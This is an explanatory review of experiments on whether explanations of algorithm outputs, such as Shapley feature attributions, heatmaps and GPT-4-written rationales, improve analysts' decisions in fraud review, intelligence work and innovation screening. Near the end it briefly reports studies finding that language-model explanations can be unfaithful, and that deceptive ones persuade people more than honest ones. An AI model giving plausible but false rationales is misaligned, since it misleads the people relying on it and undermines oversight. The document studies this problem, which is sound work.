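# Does explaining an algorithm's outputs change how analysts judge and report, and for whom?

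## What is explained to analysts, and what an experiment compares

An analyst assesses incomplete information for someone else and has to justify the assessment, usually in writing. Analysts in intelligence, policing, fraud detection and finance increasingly start from an algorithm's output, such as a risk score or a ranked list of crimes that one offender may have committed. Many of these systems also show an explanation of why or how the algorithm produced the output. Experiments can measure how the explanation changes an analyst's decision, reasoning and report, beyond the effect of the output alone. The effect of the explanation may differ between simple and complex tasks, and between new and experienced analysts.

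*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes a large online merchant whose model scores every purchase from 0 to 1,000 for fraud risk. The system approves purchases that score under 500 and rejects those above 617, and people review the ones in between. A reviewer looks at the billing and shipping addresses, the goods, the location of the buyer's computer and the card's history, then approves the purchase, declines it or passes it to a senior colleague.

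Suppose an algorithm gives a purchase a fraud score of 560. One version of the screen shows the reviewer that score and the transaction details. Another version also shows the six inputs that moved the score most, in red if they pushed it towards fraud and in green if they pushed it away. Over enough purchases, any difference between the decisions on the two screens is the effect of the explanation.

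### From information to report

Fraud reviewers settle a purchase in about a minute, whereas intelligence analysts may spend months on one question. Interviews with intelligence analysts give the best picture of where an explanation could enter their work. In *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis*, Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues asked six experienced analysts in UK defence intelligence to retell one memorable task from start to end. Their specialisms ranged from cyber threats to shipping and terrorist groups, but their accounts followed much the same sequence. The work starts with a customer's question or an event that the analyst spots. The analyst works out what the customer really needs and already knows, then uses intuition to form a provisional story that fills gaps in the information and suggests where to search. The analyst follows lines of inquiry, arrives at hypotheses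 and defends them against colleagues' challenges. Finally, the analyst writes up the claim, setting out the judgement with its caveats and an audit trail back to the sources.

The stages of intelligence analysis overlap. Kang and Stasko (2014), in *Characterizing the intelligence analysis process through a longitudinal field study*, followed three teams of trainee analysts through ten-week projects. In the ninth week, the teams were still collecting material while analysing and writing. Dhami and Careless (2021) likewise report from earlier research that intelligence analysts do not routinely follow a logical, ordered workflow. The trainees' instructor told Kang and Stasko that how analysts think about a problem drives their judgements far more than the data does. If that is right, it matters for explanations, because most of them are lists of data.

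*Preliminary Perspectives on Information Passing in the Intelligence Community* (Block, Bookner and colleagues, 2023) presents preliminary findings from interviews with US analysts who had between six months and 26 years of experience. Analysts received work through formal requests and through "hair on fire" visits from colleagues that disrupted their day. Finished reports waited for secondary checks, and some sat unread in a database until somebody telephoned the people who needed them.

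So the eventual reader may never see the algorithm's screen, and even the analyst may not see everything behind it. In *To Know What You Do Not Know* (2024), van Gerwen, Constantino and colleagues point out that threat-intelligence analysts often build on findings whose underlying data they cannot open. An analyst who receives conclusions from two others has little means of judging how uncertain the original sources were. The UK's Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ commissioned CETaS's *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024) to study how to communicate AI-derived intelligence to senior decision-makers.

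An explanation could help at several points along this path, by suggesting what to check next, giving colleagues something to argue with, or supplying material for the written justification. Analysts do ask for explanations. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, a 2026 study of an AI assistant in a security operations centre, one analyst said they "would need to see the pathway" to the assistant's conclusion to trust it more. Hepenstal and colleagues argue that without some view of the reasoning, analysts cannot apply their expertise to a result or learn from it. But wanting an explanation is weak evidence that it helps, and much of its effect depends on the kind of explanation.

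### Three kinds of explanation

Suppose the same purchase has a shipping address that does not match the card's billing address, and the buyer opened the account today.

A **feature attribution** gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. For this purchase, it might be "address mismatch +30, new account +20". Police analysts work with a version of this. Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage*, studied a tool at the UK's National Crime Agency that ranks past sexual offences by the probability that they share an offender with the case under investigation. Each probability has five coloured cells beside it, one each for similarity of method, distance, time elapsed, time of day and victim's age. A deeper colour means that the input contributed more.

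**Process transparency** is a description of what the system does, its aims and its limits. For the retailer, it might state that the model estimates the risk of fraud from past transactions, leaves purchases with mid-range scores to people, and has no access to what customers say on the telephone. The reviewer would read the same text beside every purchase. In *Developing conversational agents for use in criminal investigations*, Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues similarly distinguish the explainability of results from a user's ability to inspect and verify a system's goals and constraints.

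A **written rationale** is an explanation in ordinary prose, now usually written by a language model. Here it might read, "This order is suspicious because a day-old account is sending goods to an address unconnected with the card." It uses the same facts as the feature attribution but presents them as an argument about the purchase. It also resembles what the analyst has to write, and could go into the report almost unchanged. According to *CIA Moves to Embed AI Across Intelligence Workflows*, the agency plans AI "co-workers" that help to draft assessments while officers keep the final judgement. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the agency's journal, warns that analysts may give such text too much weight because it sounds authoritative and mimics human reasoning.

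*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) also covers counterfactual explanations, which state what would have to be different for the output to change. A confidence level alone does not count as an explanation, because it adds to the output without giving a reason for it. One senior security analyst in that study described the difference as "Confidence tells me what, rationales tell me why".

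The +30 accounts for the score, but it does not establish that mismatched addresses cause fraud or that this buyer is a thief. Feature attributions alone neither identify relevant causes nor address how a decision affects people's beliefs and actions. *Understanding The Problem Of Explanation When Using Artificial Intelligence In Intelligence Analysis*, by Baber, McCormick and Apperley, makes relevant causes the first of its guidelines for explanations. *Why Are You Telling Me That?*, by Baber, adds that an explanation should cover those effects on people as well as how the system reached the decision.

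### Where the numbers in a feature attribution come from

Many feature attributions use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the people who produced it. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate it with a company that wants to share its profit fairly among employees, and knows what profit every possible group of them would have made. In a model, the inputs take the place of the employees and the output takes the place of the profit. Write $v(S)$ for the output when only the inputs in the set $S$ are present, and $D$ for the set of all $d$ inputs. The contribution of input $i$ is then

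$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is the change in the output when input $i$ is added to a set that lacks it. The fraction weights each change so that the sum equals the average change over every order in which the inputs could be added.

Two inputs, the address mismatch (A) and the new account (B), are enough to show this. The model's risk estimate is 10% with neither, 30% with A alone, 20% with B alone and 60% with both.

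| Order of arrival | Points A adds | Points B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 30 − 10 = 20 | 60 − 30 = 30 |
| B, then A | 60 − 20 = 40 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
| Average | 30 | 20 |

A contributes 30 points and B contributes 20. Added to the starting 10, they give the 60% on the screen. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, require three properties of an attribution. The starting value and the contributions must add up exactly to the model's output, an absent input must get zero, and an input's number must not fall if the model changes so that the input matters at least as much as before. They proved that only the Shapley value has all three properties, and their method, SHAP, has become one of the standard ways to explain a model.

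A reviewer can't tell from the two Shapley values what the score would be if one of the features were absent. On its own A adds 20 points and B adds 10, so 20 of the 50 extra points appear only when the two occur together, and the Shapley value splits those equally. Suppose the reviewer phones the customer, learns that the parcel is a gift and stops worrying about the address mismatch (A). Subtracting A's 30 points from 60% leaves 30%, but the model gives 20% for a new account without a mismatch. A different model, with 40% for A alone and 30% for B alone, would produce the same attribution, and for that model 30% would be correct.

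Every purchase has a shipping address of some sort, so to calculate a result "without A", software has to put a substitute value in its place. Chen and colleagues show that the choice of substitute can change how much an input appears to contribute. In one of their examples, a model uses height, weight and gender, and the substitute for every input is zero. A man's gender contributes nothing to his result if the data code men as 0, but −10 if they code men as 1, even though the two models are equivalent. Averaging over many substitute values avoids this problem but requires another choice. The software can draw substitutes that fit the inputs still present, in which case correlated inputs share the credit, even ones that the model does not use. Or it can ignore those correlations and feed the model combinations that may never occur in reality.

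The calculation also grows quickly, because each extra input doubles the number of sets. Most software therefore estimates the values or exploits the structure of a particular type of model. An alternative method, LIME, fits a simple linear model to the complex model's behaviour around the case being explained. Screen space is limited too. The fraud reviewers in the study by Amarasinghe and colleagues saw only the six largest contributions, which need not add up to the score.

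### What to compare with what

An experiment on explained algorithms can compare three conditions. Analysts get only the case material in the first (no algorithm), the case material and the algorithm's score in the second (output-only), and an explanation as well in the third. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) turned this sequence into a test method for fraud detection.

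To isolate the effect of the explanation, an experiment must compare analysts who see only the score with analysts who see the score and an explanation. Suppose analysts decide correctly in 70% of cases unaided, 80% with the score, and 78% with the score and an explanation. Comparing 78% with 70% would suggest that explainable AI improved decisions by eight points, but the score added ten points and the explanation took two away. Amarasinghe and colleagues find this error in a well-known study of clinicians. Five anaesthesiologists judged from surgical records which patients were at risk of low blood oxygen, with and without a system that showed both a prediction and its reasons. The doctors did better with the system, but none of them worked with the prediction alone, so the study provides no evidence that the explanations helped.

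Even with the right conditions, it is still unclear what about the explanation made the difference. An extra box on the screen might make people slow down and think, whatever it contains. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore added two placebo conditions. In one, the explanation listed inputs picked at random, and in the other it listed useless inputs, such as the seconds in the transaction's timestamp. If a placebo helps as much as the real explanation, then the content of the real explanation is not what helps.

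Working analysts are scarce, which limits how studies can be designed. Amarasinghe and colleagues had three, too few to assign different people to different conditions, so they randomly assigned transactions instead and took all three analysts through the stages in a fixed order. By the time the analysts saw the explanations, they had also had more practice. Woodhams and colleagues had six volunteers, who all saw the probabilities together with the coloured cells. Their study can show how analysts use an explained output, but not what the explanation added, because no group saw the output alone.

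To find out for whom explanations work, an experiment must compare results with and without explanations in at least two groups of analysts. If an explanation raises accuracy by four points for novices and one point for veterans, the interaction effect is three points. Veterans may also be more accurate overall or trust the system less, but neither difference shows that explanations affect the two groups differently.

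Measuring accuracy also requires a right answer. *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), distinguishes puzzles, which new information can solve, from mysteries, such as a country's foreign policy in ten years' time. Fraud review involves mostly puzzles, but much strategic intelligence involves mysteries. Dstl says its own controlled experiments helped less with mysteries than it had hoped, because there were too few analysts and nobody could know what would have happened after a different decision. Van Gerwen and colleagues add that the usual experimental methods in cybersecurity assume complete and correct inputs from known sources, which threat intelligence rarely offers. For such work, researchers can instead have raters score the reasoning and the report.

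### Why an explanation should help

Amarasinghe and colleagues expected explanations to direct analysts' attention to the relevant data and help them confirm or override the model. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. The explanation is faithful to the algorithm.
2. The analyst reads it.
3. It helps the analyst tell right outputs from wrong ones.
4. The analyst acts on that.

Computer scientists have studied faithfulness, or fidelity, more than the other premises, because they can often test it without analysts. Jesus and colleagues describe the usual test, which checks whether the simplified model behind an explanation behaves like the model it is supposed to explain. A Shapley attribution is fairly faithful, though this depends on the choice of substitute values. A written rationale may not be faithful, since a language model can write plausible reasons for a score that was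 produced in some other way. Placebo explanations test whether faithfulness helps analysts. If analysts do equally well when given random reasons, faithfulness cannot be what helps them.

Designers tend to assume that analysts read the explanation. Woodhams and colleagues tested this with an eye-tracker that recorded each analyst's gaze 1,000 times a second as they worked down the list of crimes. Gaze data can show that an analyst looked at a cell, but not whether they understood it. Experiments that vary the complexity of the task also test the assumption, because an analyst with dozens of documents open has more need of a guide to what matters but less attention to spare for one.

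The hardest premise is that explanations help people tell right outputs from wrong ones, which requires the reasons behind wrong outputs to look worse to the analyst than the reasons behind right ones. Suppose an algorithm gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases right, and an analyst follows it when its reasons look sound and reverses it when they do not. If the reasons look sound in 72 of the 80 right cases and only 5 of the 20 wrong ones, the analyst makes 87 correct decisions. If they look sound in 72 of the right cases and 18 of the wrong ones, the analyst makes 74, fewer than the 80 she would get by ignoring the explanations and always following the algorithm. Experiments that count correct decisions test this premise, especially when they separately measure over-reliance, which means following the algorithm when it is wrong. Studies of written rationales test it where the risk looks greatest,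 since fluent prose can make a bad recommendation sound as good as a sound one. Comparisons of novices with veterans are also relevant, because an analyst has to know that new customers often send gifts before "address mismatch +30" looks like a poor reason.

An analyst who spots a bad reason in an explanation may still do nothing about it. Overriding the system takes time and may need defending to a supervisor, and a fraud reviewer can always escalate the purchase instead. In intelligence work, analysts can also act on an explanation by adding a caveat or an alternative hypothesis to the report, or by lowering its stated level of confidence. Experiments that score analysts' reasoning and written reports test whether analysts act on explanations, and can detect a benefit or a harm even when the decision stays the same.

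## Whether explanations make analysts' decisions more accurate

People who see explanations often follow the algorithm more. This makes their decisions more accurate only if most of the additional outputs they follow are right, so following it more does not by itself show better judgement. Suppose an algorithm is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases. An analyst who sees only the outputs follows 90% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones, so she decides 82 cases correctly. With explanations, she follows 95% and 75%, and decides 81 correctly.

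| | Output only | Output and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs she follows (of 80) | 72 | 76 |
| Wrong outputs she follows (of 20) | 10 | 15 |
| Wrong outputs she overrules (of 20) | 10 | 5 |
| Decisions that match the algorithm | 82 | 91 |
| Correct decisions | 82 | 81 |

Reliance is how often the analyst's final decision follows the algorithm, and here it rises from 82 cases to 91. Over-reliance, which is following the algorithm when it is wrong, rises from 10 of the 20 wrong outputs to 15. Accuracy, the share of correct decisions, falls from 82% to 81%, because she gains four cases by following the algorithm more often when it is right and loses five by following it more often when it is wrong. Her confidence, meaning how sure she says she is of a decision, can rise even when her accuracy falls.

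Write $a$ for the share of outputs that are right, and $\Delta r$ and $\Delta w$ for the changes in the shares of right and wrong outputs that she follows. Then

$$\text{change in accuracy}=a\,\Delta r-(1-a)\,\Delta w$$

In the example, this is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 25 = −1 point. If the algorithm were right 90% of the time and her reactions to explanations stayed the same, she would gain two points. If it were right only half the time, she would lose ten. So an explanation that merely makes people more likely to follow the algorithm will look helpful in an experiment with an accurate algorithm and harmful in one with an inaccurate algorithm.

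### The average effect

The broadest estimate comes from Haag (2026), *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, a meta-analysis of 33 experiments from 27 articles, all involving decisions with a right answer. People who had an algorithm with explanations performed 0.52 standard deviations better than people who had no algorithm (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76, 4,589 participants). When the comparison was with people who saw only the algorithm's output, those with explanations performed 0.09 standard deviations better (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16, 7,706 participants).

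A standard deviation here measures how much participants differ in accuracy. If it were ten percentage points, the first effect would be about five points and the second about one. Only the second measures what the explanation itself adds. Haag concludes that most of the benefit comes from the algorithm.

In the second comparison, random differences between samples cannot account for about 50% of the variation between the experiments' results. A few unusual results cause most of this. When Haag removed five of them, the unexplained share fell to 15%, and the average effect changed only slightly, to 0.10.

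Haag then tested two things that might explain why some experiments find larger effects, the first being the quality of the research. Using a standard checklist, Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from unclear randomisation or from dropping participants after the fact. The effect was 0.05 in low-risk studies, which chance could easily produce, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.28 in high-risk studies. Without the high-risk studies, the already small average falls to 0.07 and its interval includes zero.

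The other was the type of explanation. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, examples of similar cases 0.07, and counterfactual explanations −0.02, but these differences could easily have arisen by chance. Haag could not test whether the algorithm's accuracy matters, because too few studies reported it or varied it enough. This is an important gap because, under the formula above, the value of extra compliance depends on that accuracy.

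Individual experiments still find larger gains than the meta-analysis does. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding explanations in ordinary language to an algorithm's advice raised correct decisions by 2.1 points in one pair of conditions and 3.8 in another, with no measurable drop in the share of wrong advice that participants overruled. Gains that size would be useful in a fraud department. But the meta-analysis mixes very different tasks and participants, and Haag left out experiments in which the same people worked under several conditions, the design used in the main experiments with working analysts.

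### Fraud analysts

Jesus and colleagues gave three professional fraud analysts 1,300 real purchases from an online retailer. The analysts judged 200 from the purchase details alone and 200 with the model's score as well. They judged the remaining 900 with the score and a feature attribution, 300 for each of three methods: SHAP, LIME and TreeInterpreter, which is designed for models built from decision trees.

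The analysts were right 62% of the time with the details alone, 51% with the score, and between 57% and 60% with an explanation. The 11-point drop with the score was statistically significant at the researchers' fairly lenient threshold of 0.10 (p = 0.08). More than half of that drop disappeared when analysts had an explanation, but this is weak evidence that explanations helped, because the gain was not significant even at that threshold. Amarasinghe and colleagues later wrote that the earlier experiment had found a significant gain in accuracy from explanations, but Jesus and colleagues had reported that the gain was not significant.

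An accuracy of 51% is also suspiciously close to chance. The researchers had chosen the purchases so that half were fraudulent, compared with about 15% in the retailer's normal review queue. The analysts still approved most purchases and caught between a quarter and just over a third of the fraud, which greatly lowers accuracy when half the sample is fraudulent.

Explanations did affect how often the analysts agreed with one another. On purchases that all three reviewed, pairs of analysts agreed 77% of the time with the details alone, 63% with the score, 64% with SHAP and 85% with LIME. A single input appeared in 90% of LIME's explanations, so perhaps the analysts converged because they kept seeing the same reason. The shared set was small, so this is only a hint, but it is a warning for managers who treat consistency between analysts as a sign of quality, because accuracy was no better with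 LIME than with SHAP.

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same three analysts, using purchases they had not seen before and a setup closer to their daily work. The fraud rate was the real 15%, analysts could escalate doubtful cases, and each experimental condition had 500 purchases. The researchers also replaced accuracy as the main measure of success, because accuracy gives equal weight to a $20 purchase and a $2,000 one, and to a lost sale and a successful theft, while the retailer does not.

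Their alternative measures the revenue lost through wrong decisions. After consulting the analysts, they assumed that approving a fraudulent purchase costs three times its value, once fees, penalties and the encouragement to other thieves are included. Declining a good purchase costs less. There is a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the customer, whose future purchases are worth three times this one, so the expected cost is 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times the value. On a $100 purchase, the two mistakes cost $300 and $80. Write $F$ for the total value of the frauds that analysts approve, $D$ for the good purchases they decline and $L$ for all the good purchases. Then

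$$\text{share of revenue lost}=\frac{3F+0.8D}{4L}$$

The 4 in the denominator is the value of a good purchase now plus the customer's future purchases.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy (%) | Fraud caught (%) | Revenue lost (%) | Average time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 76.6 | 48.6 | 9.5 | 79.2 |
| Details and score | 82.2 | 49.3 | 8.9 | 51.3 |
| Score and SHAP | 81.9 | 38.4 | 9.7 | 67.3 |
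| Score and TreeInterpreter | 80.9 | 40.5 | 10.0 | 65.6 |
| Score and LIME | 83.2 | 38.7 | 11.6 | 57.7 |
| Score and random inputs | 82.7 | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.3 |
| Score and useless inputs | 81.2 | 29.9 | 9.7 | 62.2 |

The score raised analysts' accuracy by almost six points, but the fall in lost revenue, from 9.5% to 8.9%, was too small to distinguish from chance. Analysts were more accurate only because they declined fewer good purchases. They caught no more fraud, which affects revenue more. Accuracy is also a poor measure here because someone who approved every purchase without looking would have been right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts in any condition.

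None of the three explanation methods differed significantly from the score alone in accuracy or in revenue lost. LIME had the highest accuracy in the table but also the greatest loss. With about 75 frauds in each condition, however, the gap between LIME and the score alone is roughly eight frauds, too few to conclude that LIME did harm. The analysts also caught less fraud with the placebo explanations, but these all came late in the experiment, so the order of the stages may be the reason.

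The measurable effect of the explanations was to increase the average time per purchase, by about 16 seconds for SHAP and about 14 for TreeInterpreter. These averages include ten minutes added for each purchase that an analyst escalated. The analysts also saw SHAP first, and Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the analysts later learned to ignore unhelpful explanations.

The analysts were more confident in their decisions with real explanations than with the score alone. In the longer version of their paper, Amarasinghe and colleagues report that the analysts were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME, the condition in which the retailer lost the most. Growing familiarity with the task cannot fully explain the increase, because the placebos came last and confidence fell back to about the level of the score alone.

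The analysts noticed that the random and useless reasons in the placebo explanations were poor, since they rated the information much lower. Even so, they decided about as well as before and escalated no more often. In interviews afterwards, they asked for context that the attributions lacked, such as how the highlighted inputs compared with past decisions. They also wanted the software to use the explanations to rearrange the screen so that they would not have to scan the whole transaction.

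### More confidence without more accuracy

Results from three analysts at one retailer are weak evidence for a general conclusion. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, ran a larger test with 37 participants and 3,735 case reviews. The cases came from five datasets covering card fraud, two kinds of credit risk, income and the health of pregnant women. Only five participants were professional fraud analysts, and many of the others knew machine learning well, so the experiment is mostly evidence about technically literate people who do not review fraud for a living.

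The researchers compared eight versions of the Shapley value, which differ in the values they substitute for missing inputs. Participants saw a risk score and, in most conditions, a bar chart of the four largest contributions to the score, with short automatically generated sentences about them. They decided whether the case was a risk, then rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong. Only the explanation on the screen differed between conditions, and a control condition had none.

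No version reliably improved accuracy. The odds of a correct decision ranged from 24% lower than in the control condition to 19% higher, and chance could have produced any of these differences. No version reliably made reviews faster, and with one, the median review took 16% longer.

Three of the eight versions clearly raised confidence, increasing the odds of a higher rating by between 49% and 58%. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues write that explanations consistently increased confidence, which is a little strong because some of the eight estimates are tiny, though all are positive. The null result for accuracy is also uncertain because the estimates are imprecise. If participants were right 80% of the time without explanations, the margin of error on a typical estimate of their accuracy with explanations would run from about 73% to 85%. That range easily includes a benefit of two or three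 points, and it also includes a harm.

The same experiment tested the automated measures that many developers use as a shortcut for judging explanations. One method is to remove the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and check how quickly the model becomes uncertain. None of the standard measures predicted that participants would find an explanation clearer or feel more confident. Explanations that concentrated on a few inputs, which designers usually prefer, were associated with lower confidence.

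In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered hard questions alone, then saw an algorithm's answer, then saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the algorithm's answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence rose significantly after the explanation, but accuracy did not. An analyst who has to state a level of confidence in a report can therefore give readers a firmer claim without better grounds for it, even if the judgement itself stays the same.

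### Explanations that people can check

Factory workers and radiologists have done much better with explanations. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments that randomly assigned people to see either a score alone or the same score with a heatmap, a coloured overlay that marks the parts of an image that influenced the score. The participants were not analysts in the sense used here, but they did tasks from their own jobs.

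At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers inspected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective, with a picture of a faultless board for comparison. Their balanced accuracy (the average of the share of good boards they passed and the share of defective boards they caught) was 88.6% with the score alone and 96.3% with the heatmap. With the heatmap, workers followed more of the algorithm's correct outputs (98.6% against 93.5%) and overruled more of its wrong ones (96.9% against 86.4%). They took about five seconds per board either way.

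In the other experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Their balanced accuracy rose from 79.1% without heatmaps to 83.8% with them. The radiologists followed 82.1% of the algorithm's correct outputs with heatmaps and 72.4% without. But heatmaps also increased over-reliance, as the radiologists overruled only 50.8% of the wrong outputs, down from 57.7%. They caught 90.4% of the lesions in both conditions, so the whole improvement came from fewer false alarms.

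Much of the gain arose because the algorithms in these experiments were usually right. Their published success rates imply that they were wrong on only five of the 200 boards and five of the 50 X-rays. By the formula above, ordinary accuracy in the factory experiment rose by about five points, of which only a quarter of a point came from catching more of the algorithm's mistakes. The radiologists gained almost nine points by following correct outputs and lost less than one by following wrong ones. The figures on over-reliance also rest on only five images in each experiment, which is very few to support a claim that heatmaps help people spot errors.

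Fraud analysts, by contrast, mainly see purchases that the model classifies with low confidence, so they have much less to gain from trusting it more. If Senoner and colleagues had shown their workers only the boards that were hardest for the algorithm to classify, the heatmaps might have helped less.

The explanations also differ in what a person can do with them. A heatmap shows a worker which part of the board to inspect. If it highlights an empty space where the reference picture shows a component, the board is defective. If it highlights a speck of dust, the algorithm has made a mistake. A fraud analyst who reads "address mismatch +30" already has both addresses on the screen, and nothing there establishes whether the buyer is committing fraud.

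The contrast between the two heatmap experiments fits this account. A missing component is easy to see once it is pointed out, but a faint shadow on an X-ray may remain ambiguous. Over-reliance rose only among the radiologists. Senoner and colleagues also repeated the factory task online with people who had no inspection experience, and heatmaps still raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points. It helps that checking a marked spot against a reference picture takes little expertise.

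This is still a guess from comparing experiments that differ in many ways. For example, the factory workers had seconds per case and the fraud analysts about a minute, and a pointer to the right place helps more when time is short. An experiment to settle the question would keep the task and the algorithm the same and vary only whether people can check the explanation. For an intelligence analyst, the nearest equivalent of a heatmap would be a link to the passage in a source document that changed the score. That would work only if the analyst can open the source, and threat-intelligence analysts often cannot.

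### How explanations can make wrong advice persuasive

An explanation that nobody can check may still make an algorithm seem competent. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with 200 lay people, who judged whether each of twelve used cars was worth more than $15,000. All received an algorithm's advice, and a randomly chosen half also saw a SHAP explanation. The original model was right 98% of the time, but the researchers altered some of its inputs so that the advice in the experiment was right only half the time.

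Across both groups, the average participant gave up a correct first judgement for wrong advice 1.0 times in twelve cases, and corrected a wrong one after right advice 0.6 times. Following the algorithm therefore did slightly more harm than good, as one would expect from advice no more accurate than a coin toss.

After the task, participants rated how transparent and competent the algorithm seemed and how responsible it was for the outcome. Matschak and colleagues fitted a statistical model of the links between these ratings and participants' behaviour, in which a coefficient of zero means no link. People who found the algorithm more transparent also thought it more competent (0.80), and those who thought it more competent gave in to wrong advice more often (0.27). Multiplying these coefficients gives an indirect link of 0.21 between transparency and giving in. People who found the algorithm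 more transparent also held it more responsible for the outcome (0.66), and those who held it more responsible gave in more often (0.33), which gives a second indirect link of 0.22.

The direct link was −0.26, in the opposite direction to both routes. Among people who felt the same about the algorithm's competence and responsibility, those who found it more transparent gave in to wrong advice less often, which is the benefit designers hope for. The three links add up to +0.17, so on balance a greater sense of transparency went with more harmful changes of mind. No link through competence or responsibility to helpful changes of mind was statistically significant.

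The responsibility route is the more worrying one for analysts. Having to justify an assessment gives them a reason to examine it closely, and an algorithm's explanation may make the assessment seem already justified. Estimating car prices involves no such duty, however, so professional accountability might weaken the effect among analysts.

The experiment is better evidence of how explanations could cause harm than of whether they did. The researchers randomised the explanation, but not how transparent, competent or responsible the algorithm seemed. Participants rated these qualities after making their decisions, so people who had followed the advice may have talked themselves into trusting the algorithm. The correlation between seeing an explanation and following wrong advice was only 0.105, which could easily be chance in a sample of 200. Explanations did make the algorithm seem more transparent,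 but only modestly.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), a language model wrote the explanations in prose. With these explanations, people relied more on the algorithm mainly in cases where it was wrong, and overall accuracy did not meaningfully change.

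## What a written rationale adds to a recommendation

A fraud reviewer who sees "address mismatch +30" still has to work out what the number means for the purchase she is reviewing. A written rationale explains the meaning and gives her a reason she can adopt as her own. It can also cover matters that are hard to express as inputs, such as whether a business plan makes sense.

But Sarkar (2024) argues that the rationales language models write are not really explanations, because they do not accurately reflect the process that produced the output. False rationales can also be convincing. *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) analysed 11,780 judgements from 589 participants and found that deceptive explanations were more persuasive than accurate and honest ones. Deliberate deception is an extreme case,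 but software that isn't designed to deceive also makes mistakes, and its rationales may read equally well when it does.

### Innovation judges at MIT Solve

*The Narrative AI Advantage*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, reports the largest field experiment on written rationales. It took place at MIT Solve, a programme that funds start-ups working on social problems. The researchers randomly picked 48 of the 531 entries to Solve's 2024 health challenge and asked 228 people to screen them, producing 3,002 decisions. Seventy-two of the screeners were Solve staff, reviewers or affiliates, and 156 were students and recent graduates, mostly business undergraduates. None were analysts in the sense used here, but they had to read incomplete material quickly and name the criterion behind each rejection.

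Screeners judged each entry against five criteria while a timer counted down from two and a half minutes. Solve's staff regard three of the criteria as objective: whether the entry has at least a prototype, addresses the challenge and uses technology. They regard the other two as subjective: whether the entry is complete and intelligible, and whether it is good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time.

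OpenAI's GPT-4 assessed every entry on every criterion. It wrote out step-by-step reasons, summarised them and then gave a probability that the entry met the criterion. The researchers treated anything under 75% as a fail. Each screener worked in two of three conditions, in random order: no recommendations, GPT-4's verdicts alone, or its verdicts with rationales of about 200 words. The table gives the percentage of decisions that agreed with GPT-4.

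| | No recommendation | Recommendation only | Recommendation and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| All entries | 54 | 73 | 75 |
| GPT-4 recommended passing | 78 | 88 | 88 |
| GPT-4 recommended rejecting | 38 | 60 | 65 |
| Rejecting on objective criteria | 59 | 82 | 79 |
| Rejecting on subjective criteria | 24 | 44 | 56 |

The recommendation alone raised agreement by 19 points, and the rationale added only two more on average. The rationale had a larger effect when GPT-4 recommended rejecting an entry on subjective grounds, raising agreement by about 12 points (p = 0.006). It made no significant difference when the grounds were objective, and none at all when GPT-4 recommended passing an entry. Experts and non-experts reacted similarly to the rejections.

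A likely reason is that screeners could check the objective claims. If GPT-4 writes that an entry has no prototype, a screener can look for one. The screener has no similar way to check a claim that the entry is too vague to deserve a reviewer's time, and may accept it because it is well written. But GPT-4 rejected only 28 of the 48 entries, so a few unusually convincing rationales could account for much of the effect.

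The extra agreement made screeners harsher. They rejected 32% of entries unaided, 38% with the recommendation and 43% with the rationale as well. Versions of the paper differ on whether this improved their decisions. In a supplementary analysis in the 2024 version, Lane and colleagues used ratings from outside judges and found that screeners with only the recommendation selected better entries than both other groups. The 2025 version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues), reports that both groups with AI outperformed the group without it, and that the rationale brought no further improvement. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a newer version in which decisions improved only when screeners saw the recommendation without the rationale.

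The versions also differ in emphasis. In 2024, Lane and colleagues stressed the difference between objective and subjective criteria, and the skill of questioning an AI's advice. In 2025, they presented the result as a failure of human oversight, and attributed screeners' agreement with the AI to how persuasive the rationales were and how consistent they were across criteria. In the 2025 abstract, they describe screeners with AI as "19% more likely" to agree with it, which must mean about 19 percentage points, since a rise from 54% to 73% is a relative increase of 35%. All the versions describe the same experiment, so the later ones are new analyses and not replications. In every version, the comparison that isolates the rationale shows that it increased compliance without improving decisions.

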